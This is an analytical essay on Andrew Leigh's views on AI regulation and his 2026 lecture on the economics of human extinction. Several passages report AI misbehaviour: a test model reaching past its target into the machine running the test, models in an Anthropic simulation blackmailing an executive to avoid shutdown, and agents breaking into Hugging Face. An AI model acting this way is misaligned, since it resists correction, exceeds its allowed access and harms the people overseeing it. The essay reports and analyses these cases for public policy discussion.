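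These ideas would work well against hidden commissions, which consumer law already covers if they mislead people. They would do less about collusion, because a program that keeps prices high is serving the seller who owns it. The records would show whether a manager told the program to collude, but if nobody did, they would show only that it learned what was profitable. Leigh said governments should strengthen the law "where gaps are clear", and this looks like such a gap, but he didn't say what the new rule should be.

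### From mandatory guardrails to existing law

Other ministers handle most AI regulation. Ed Husic, the industry minister until May 2025, developed a plan for mandatory guardrails. Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton now hold that portfolio, as Open Forum's *Risks and opportunities* noted in August 2026. Amanda Rishworth handles AI in the workplace. Leigh covers competition, productivity and, with the states, consumer law.

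He did take a side, however, by calling for light regulation of AI. In June 2025 the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, supported minimal regulation, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Treasurer Jim Chalmers Backs Light-Touch AI Rules in Productivity Push* (2025). Two weeks later the same newspaper's Karp (2025) reported in *Unions Criticize Andrew Leigh’s Assurances That Artificial Intelligence Won’t Eliminate Jobs* that business had welcomed Leigh's call, while unions called it "presumptuous" to suggest that AI wouldn't destroy jobs. By August the government was moving to drop its planned AI legislation, according to Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025). Labor's MPs were split, and the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had just said that new AI laws should be a last resort.

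That October, Leigh announced the results of a Treasury review, which found that consumer law gives people the same protections when they buy AI products as when they buy anything else. In the June 2026 speech, Leigh explained that a misleading statement is still misleading when a model produces it.

The government published a National AI Plan in December 2025 and then set up an AI Safety Institute. In his mid-2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton said the institute had begun testing the most advanced models in its first month. He said it wasn't a regulator and that existing agencies would regulate AI in their own fields, with stronger powers where they needed them. Charlton compared AI to aircraft, which can't fly without a certificate of airworthiness, though the institute can't stop a model from being used.

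In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a framework of AI standards and said Australia had to set its terms before companies built "whatever they want, wherever they want". Karen Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, described a party in which some wanted to offer AI companies legal exemptions and others wanted "to put the whole thing in a box". Capital Brief's *Bargaining chips* described the speech as aimed largely at unions worried about a hands-off approach. HRD's *Government moves to rein in workplace AI* reported that unions had by then won a forum on workplace AI, but no veto.

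Leigh has also tried to reassure workers. In *AI helping shape a better future* (2025), published in The Canberra Times, he wrote that rich countries are short of workers rather than jobs. He repeated some of this in a November 2026 Brisbane radio interview, which he posted as *Transcript - ABC Radio Brisbane* (2026). There he urged firms to use AI to remove drudgery from jobs instead of replacing the people in them. He proposed no rule to make firms do so, saying only that they owe something to their staff and the public. When the interviewer asked whether Australia should build its own models, Leigh said the most advanced ones were "largely the preserve" of the United States and China. He said Australia would do better with products built on top of those models, such as Harrison.ai's software for reading medical scans.

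### A light touch and the fear of superintelligence

In November 2025, between the consumer law review and the National AI Plan, The Sydney Morning Herald published Leigh's book review *Has the Creation of Superintelligent AI Set Us on the Path to Extinction?* (2025). The book was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American researchers on AI risk, argue that superintelligence would kill everyone.

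Leigh opened with a 2024 test in which OpenAI asked a new model to break into a computer and retrieve a secret code. The target computer was offline by mistake, so the model could not break into it. Instead, the model found a way into the computer running the test and copied the code from there. Leigh wrote that nobody had built a cheater, but the system had decided that cheating was the best way to succeed.

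He then listed well-known people's estimates of the chance that superintelligence would be catastrophic: 10 per cent for Ord, 15 for the competition expert Lina Khan, 25 for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, 50 for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 95 for Yudkowsky. These aren't quite comparable, because Ord's figure accounts for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence this century. His estimate of the risk if it is built must therefore be higher.

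Leigh placed Yudkowsky and Soares "well outside the mainstream", but he reported their arguments fairly and without rebuttal. He didn't defend Russell's approach, which he had preferred in 2021, against their argument that nobody can give a machine the right preferences without understanding how it works. He concluded that if they were even close to right, superintelligence deserved "a fuller place in the public conversation". Leigh didn't mention that they go much further in the book and call for an international halt to the race to build superintelligence.

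A person can consistently fear superintelligence and want few new rules for shopping software. If a chatbot misleads a customer, a court can order a refund and lawmakers can learn from the case, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. Rules about chatbots in Australian shops also would not make an AI laboratory in California safer.

But the guardrails that the government proposed in September 2024 and later dropped covered both high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or health care, and the most capable general-purpose models, because nobody could foresee everything those models might do. Dropping the plan therefore meant dropping rules for the kind of system Leigh fears. He may have objected only to the rules on high-risk uses, since the reasons he has given in his speeches are nearly all about ordinary uses of AI.

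Those reasons don't apply well to superintelligence. Consumer law mostly acts after the harm. Flexibility suits a young technology only if mistakes can be corrected. Leigh also warns that big firms like complicated rules because small rivals can't afford to comply, but a rule confined to the most advanced models would affect a few very rich companies and not small retailers. His best reason is that Australia mostly uses models built elsewhere. It could still set conditions for selling them locally, but it can't control how other countries build them, which is why he proposed a treaty in 2021.

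His two concerns conflict more directly over competition. As competition minister, Leigh wants new companies to be able to challenge the leading AI developers, but more challengers would probably speed up the kind of race he warned about in his book. A government could try to address both concerns by promoting competition among the many firms that sell AI products and strictly limiting the few that build the most powerful systems, but Australia has adopted only the first of these policies.

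Leigh was an assistant minister without responsibility for AI, so he couldn't have settled this alone. But in May 2026 he began to argue for such limits in public. De Silva's article for the news agency AAP, *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*, previewed Leigh's lecture on extinction and reported that he would suggest clamping down on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. It also named him among the senior Labor figures who had argued for a light touch.

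## The 2026 lecture on the economics of human extinction

On 21 May 2026 Leigh gave the Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania, named after Lyndhurst Giblin, who like Leigh was a professor of economics and a Labor member of parliament. In the text on the Australian Treasury's website, Leigh asks how economists should treat a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. He blames incentives that act on every government and company, whoever is in charge, and doesn't mention populism, which he mainly blamed in his book. He thanked Toby Ord, Peter Singer, Joshua Gans (who had criticised the book) and Andrew Charlton (one of the ministers responsible for AI) for comments on drafts.

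### Why extinction differs from a recession

Economists often judge a policy by adding up people's wellbeing over time, with less weight on later years. Leigh's version has one extra term, S:

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, u(c_t) is the wellbeing it brings, and e^(−ρt) discounts later wellbeing at rate ρ. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. Nobody knows when extinction would happen, so E averages over possible futures, weighted by their probability.

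Suppose wellbeing runs at 100 units a year and the discount rate is 2 per cent. The whole future is then worth 100 ÷ 0.02, or 5,000 units. A recession that cuts wellbeing by 5 per cent for three years reduces that total by about 15 units. Immediate extinction would remove all 5,000, so a 1 per cent chance of it is an expected loss of 50 units, more than three such recessions. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the future is worth only 2,000 units, but the same 1 per cent chance is an expected loss of 20 units, which is still more than the loss from the recession.

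Leigh says extinction differs from other disasters in structure as well as scale, because no later generation can repair the damage. He says the same of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. But as long as the discount rate is above zero, the loss is finite, and economists can compare it with other losses.

### What the lives of people now alive would justify

Leigh's case for spending on prevention doesn't depend on valuing future people. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) worked out what Americans should pay if they cared only about themselves. US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. For example, 1,000 people who would each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of death would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk is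 worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6 per cent of GDP.

The right amount to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In his baseline, Jones assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years, at most half of it avoidable. He also assumed that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy was to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade.

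Leigh quoted a lower figure, "above 8 per cent", and attributed it to Jones's baseline, but it is the average from 10 million simulations in which Jones varied the size of the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending, still with no weight on future generations. In about two-thirds of the simulations, the best amount to spend was at least 1 per cent of GDP. In the other third it was nearly always zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

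Nobody has data on how much extinction risk a dollar of safety research removes, so 8 per cent is a poor spending target. The calculation better supports the weaker claim that current spending is far too low. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

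### Whether people who never exist lose anything

Valuing future people makes the stakes much larger, and Leigh discussed this using a distinction from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. On the total view, the total amount of wellbeing is all that matters, so an extra happy life is a gain. On person-affecting views, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody.

If everyone alive today happily chose to have no children, humanity would end in about a century without anyone being killed. On a strict person-affecting view this might not be bad at all, since people who never exist can't lose anything, but on the total view it would be one of the worst things that ever happened. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be bad on both views, but they differ on whether the loss would extend beyond the 8 billion people killed.

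Leigh leans towards the total view. He finds it hard to believe that extra lives worth living have no moral value, and notes that people talk about being good ancestors and dream about their great-great-grandchildren. This shows that people want their descendants to do well, but it's weaker evidence that having no descendants would be a loss to the people who were never born. Leigh acknowledges that the total view has difficulties but doesn't describe them. The best known is Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, much happier one.

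Another objection applies even if the total view is right. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper, argues that if the risk of extinction is high, reducing it now is usually less valuable. If the danger stayed at Ord's 1 in 6 in every century, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries. Removing this century's danger completely would raise that to six. An extra century of human life is a great deal, but far short of the trillions of lives Leigh has in mind. His larger numbers require the danger to pass eventually, and he doesn't argue in the lecture that it will.

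### Five reasons for doing too little

Leigh's second model is about why societies neglect the problem. The probability of extinction, p, depends on two things: A, the stock of dangerous capability, and D, the stock of defensive capacity. More A raises the risk and more D lowers it. Efforts at prevention, M, can work through either:

dp/dM = (∂p/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂p/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

The first product is the reduction in risk from slowing dangerous capability, and the second is the reduction from building defences. (The published text has M lowering D, which must be a slip, since prevention would then weaken defences.)

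Leigh gives five reasons why those who pay for prevention receive too little of the benefit. The first is that future people can't vote, buy insurance or sue. He notes that this counts only if their existence matters, as it does on the total view.

The second is free-riding. Human survival is a global public good, so every country benefits whether or not it helped to pay. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. Australia has a third of one per cent of the world's people, so its share of the benefit is about $330 million. It would lose money by paying for the programme alone, and each country can hope that another will pay.

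Third, companies earn money from capability, while much of the benefit of safety goes to rivals and the public. Leigh says we are better at inventing "the rifle than the gun safe". Jones described the result to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma in which each AI company thinks that slowing down alone won't stop the others, so it may as well race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that merging competitors can improve matters in some circumstances. That finding is awkward for Leigh as a competition minister, and he didn't discuss mergers in the lecture.

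Fourth, the risks are uncertain, and policymakers may underestimate them, though they could also overestimate them. Leigh's better argument is that underestimating them is worse, because a society that spends too much can cut back later but can't recover from extinction. He adds that nobody worried about nuclear weapons or rogue AI a century ago, so today's list of dangers is probably incomplete.

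The fifth reason is political. A government that prevents a disaster has no visible result to show voters, and an individual voter gains almost nothing from studying the subject. Leigh's best example is Covid-19. Many rich countries began 2020 short of protective equipment and tests, despite the warning from several earlier outbreaks, including SARS and Ebola.

These reasons explain neglect well, but the model has no numbers, so a government can't use it to decide how much of anything to buy. It can also be hard to say which stock an invention adds to. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably is a defence, but it also makes the system more useful to someone who wants to do harm.

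### Applying the model to AI

For AI, A includes more powerful and independent models, and D includes research on controlling them. Leigh repeats his book's warning about machines with the wrong goals and adds the philosopher Iason Gabriel's point that a system might follow people's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour shows, or their real interests, and that these can conflict. He had already argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist being shut down, and he now adds that it also gives the machine a reason to gather resources.

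His main evidence is a simulation by Anthropic. A model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, and most other leading models usually did the same. Anthropic designed the scenario to encourage blackmail, so the test is evidence that models can behave this way, but it doesn't measure how often they would in other situations.

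The concern has since become less hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a real company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, has investigated how the agents behaved and reasoned.

Leigh is equally worried about people who control such systems. A government or company with machine intelligence far beyond the human level might gain such a large advantage that competitors, voters and other countries could no longer restrain it. Solving the control problem wouldn't remove this danger, and might make it worse, because an obedient superintelligence would be a more dependable weapon.

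He suggests slowing recursive self-improvement or scrutinising it closely. In May, de Silva called it "a so-far theoretical concept". METR has since published an independent assessment of how much AI research at Anthropic was accelerating in October 2026.

An intelligence explosion would need each generation of AI to keep speeding up the next, so faster research alone isn't one. But in a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation. It also thought the company's survey on how its models were used gave little evidence of the overall risk. These objections support Leigh's call for closer scrutiny, since a company's own account of the danger may be incomplete. Leigh didn't say at what threshold limits should apply or who should enforce them.

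His other proposal is "wise AI", an idea from Johnson and colleagues. It would recognise the limits of its knowledge, consider other perspectives and adjust to context. The proposal resembles the idea of humble machines that Leigh borrowed from Stuart Russell in 2021, and it has a similar weakness. A system can sound humble in conversation and still resist correction when it matters, so somebody has to test what it does.

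Leigh wants more of that testing before companies release their models, along with research into how the models work. He also supports the international network of AI safety institutes, whose ten members include Australia, the United States and the European Union but not China. He thinks Australia would have the most influence by excelling at one thing, such as biosecurity or evaluating models.

He applies the same model to biology. Natural diseases rarely combine high lethality with easy transmission, but engineered ones might, and AI is making specialist knowledge easier to obtain. Leigh cites a count of 33 biological terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people. He infers that attackers have lacked ability more than desire. His remedies include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater and developing vaccines that scientists can adapt quickly. As he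 recognises, the small death toll is little guide to the chance of extinction, so his argument depends on the size of the potential loss.

### "Around 5 per cent"

Leigh relied for expert opinion on AI on *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey led by Katja Grace of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Respondents answered three differently worded questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording, and between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave more than 10 per cent.

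Leigh put it more loosely on the morning of the lecture, saying in the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Ryk Goddard, Hobart Breakfast, ABC Radio* (2026) that a typical AI researcher would answer "around 5 per cent" if asked how likely superintelligence would be to end the world once somebody built it. The survey questions didn't assume that anyone would build superintelligence, so answers to Leigh's question should be higher than the survey's, but they also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so answers about extinction alone should be lower.

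The first difference could be large. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) divide the danger into four chances: that AI able to do all valuable work arrives, that it takes over the main decisions, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that goals that start out right later go wrong and nobody can correct them. If each chance is 50 per cent, the total risk is about 19 per cent. If the AI is certain to arrive and the other chances stay at 50 per cent, the total doubles to about 38 per cent.

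The median also hides how much researchers disagree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the survey question with a median of 5 per cent had a mean of 16.2 per cent, because some respondents gave very high figures. A government calculating expected losses has good reason to use the mean, in case those respondents are right. Expertise in building AI may not help much in estimating the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

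Leigh told his radio audience that he wouldn't board a plane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing. Most people wouldn't either, but they might if it were taking them to a hospital that could save their lives. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks from AI could be worth taking if AI also greatly reduced deaths from other causes. The plane comparison works better as a point about consent, since nobody can opt out of superintelligence the way a passenger can decide not to fly.

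### Whether growth makes extinction more likely

Leigh wants economists to ask how any powerful new technology affects the hazard rate, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. He says doubling GDP is much less worthwhile if it also doubles the risk of extinction.

Growiec and Prettner calculated how much risk would be acceptable. They compared ordinary growth of 1.75 per cent a year with an AI that raises growth to 30 per cent but might kill everyone at the start. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, a planner acting for humanity should accept a risk of up to 45 per cent. If the value of money falls somewhat faster, at a rate the economists consider realistic, the limit is 0.28 per cent. (Their text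 prints 0.0028 per cent, but their table gives 0.0028 as a probability.) The limit is so low in the second case because wellbeing has a ceiling and people today are already close to it, so faster growth would add too little to justify a larger risk of extinction.

How close they are depends on how much people are assumed to consume today. The results correspond to people consuming 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. If people consume only 100 times that amount, the same formula gives a limit of about 6 per cent, just above the risk Leigh quoted on the radio. The model therefore supports his claim that a technology with a likely huge benefit and a small chance of extinction isn't obviously worth having, but it can't show whether a 5 per cent chance is too high.

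Faster growth might even make humanity safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that stagnation is risky if dangerous technology already exists. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year. The total risk is about 9.5 per cent if the stage lasts 100 years, but about 4.9 per cent if progress is twice as fast and the stage lasts 50 years. Richer societies also give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise at first and then fall. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high.

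This result is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to slow all technology, which Leigh does not. It assumes that dangerous and protective technologies speed up together, and the part about richer societies also assumes that governments respond well. Leigh argues that A is outrunning D and that governments respond badly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that the effect is ambiguous when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it, as it may with AI. They add that their work is not an argument against regulation, because growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

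### Five priorities and no bill

Leigh ended the lecture with five priorities. Governments should consider the hazard rate alongside jobs and growth, take prevention more seriously, govern the most advanced technologies with more foresight, and cooperate internationally. Economists should study survival as carefully as they study efficiency and fairness.

None of these priorities is a specific law, and Leigh said he wasn't advocating a single policy. That is reasonable in an academic lecture, but it makes the priorities hard to enforce, even if people readily endorse them. Jones, by contrast, has suggested a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. Leigh's first priority would be the most practical if a government applied it to particular decisions, though officials would need a way to estimate a hazard rate that experts can't agree on.

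In *Weakness of economics of extinction*, published in The Canberra Times in July 2026, the columnist Crispin Hull argued that the problem lay in economics itself. He wrote that Leigh considers cost-benefit analysis unable to deal with extinction because the cost is in theory infinite. Leigh said nearly the opposite. He conceded that the method is harder to apply when nobody knows the probabilities, but warned that abandoning it would lose "a disciplined way to reckon with the scale of the loss". Jones, for example, applied the method with finite numbers. Hull would be right if future wellbeing were never discounted and humanity would otherwise last for ever, since the loss would then be infinite. He is more convincing when he says that private profit won't protect people from shared dangers, but Leigh makes the same argument.

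### "What Should AI Love?"

In *What Should AI Love?*, a short speech at the National Press Club in Canberra in October 2026, Leigh returned to the question of what goals an AI system should have (Leigh, 2026). He gave extinction one sentence and spent much longer on loneliness, citing a survey in which 23 per cent of Australians in Generation Z said they would sometimes rather stay home and talk to a chatbot than go out with friends.

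Leigh noted that AI companies already publish documents setting out their systems' values, and that somebody has to decide which value takes priority when they conflict. Drawing on Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, he said AI should strengthen people's control over their own lives and their ties to each other. His position has changed significantly since 2021, when he favoured machines that learn what people want by observing them. Such a machine might observe a lonely teenager choosing a chatbot every evening and infer that the teenager wanted more time with it. Leigh now wants AI to serve people's interests even when their habits conflict with those interests, but he didn't say who should decide what those interests are.

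He also warned that time was short. If the current pace continues, he said, the systems of 2030 will be "one hundred times as capable" as today's. He had earlier cited a measure that doubles about every seven months. A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, which at that rate is nearly four years, or from October 2026 to August 2030.

His arithmetic is right, but METR's measure tracks the length of tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long those tasks take skilled people. An employee who can work alone for 100 hours isn't necessarily 100 times as capable as one who can work alone for an hour. The pace may also change. If the doubling time halved, the same hundredfold increase would come in September 2028.
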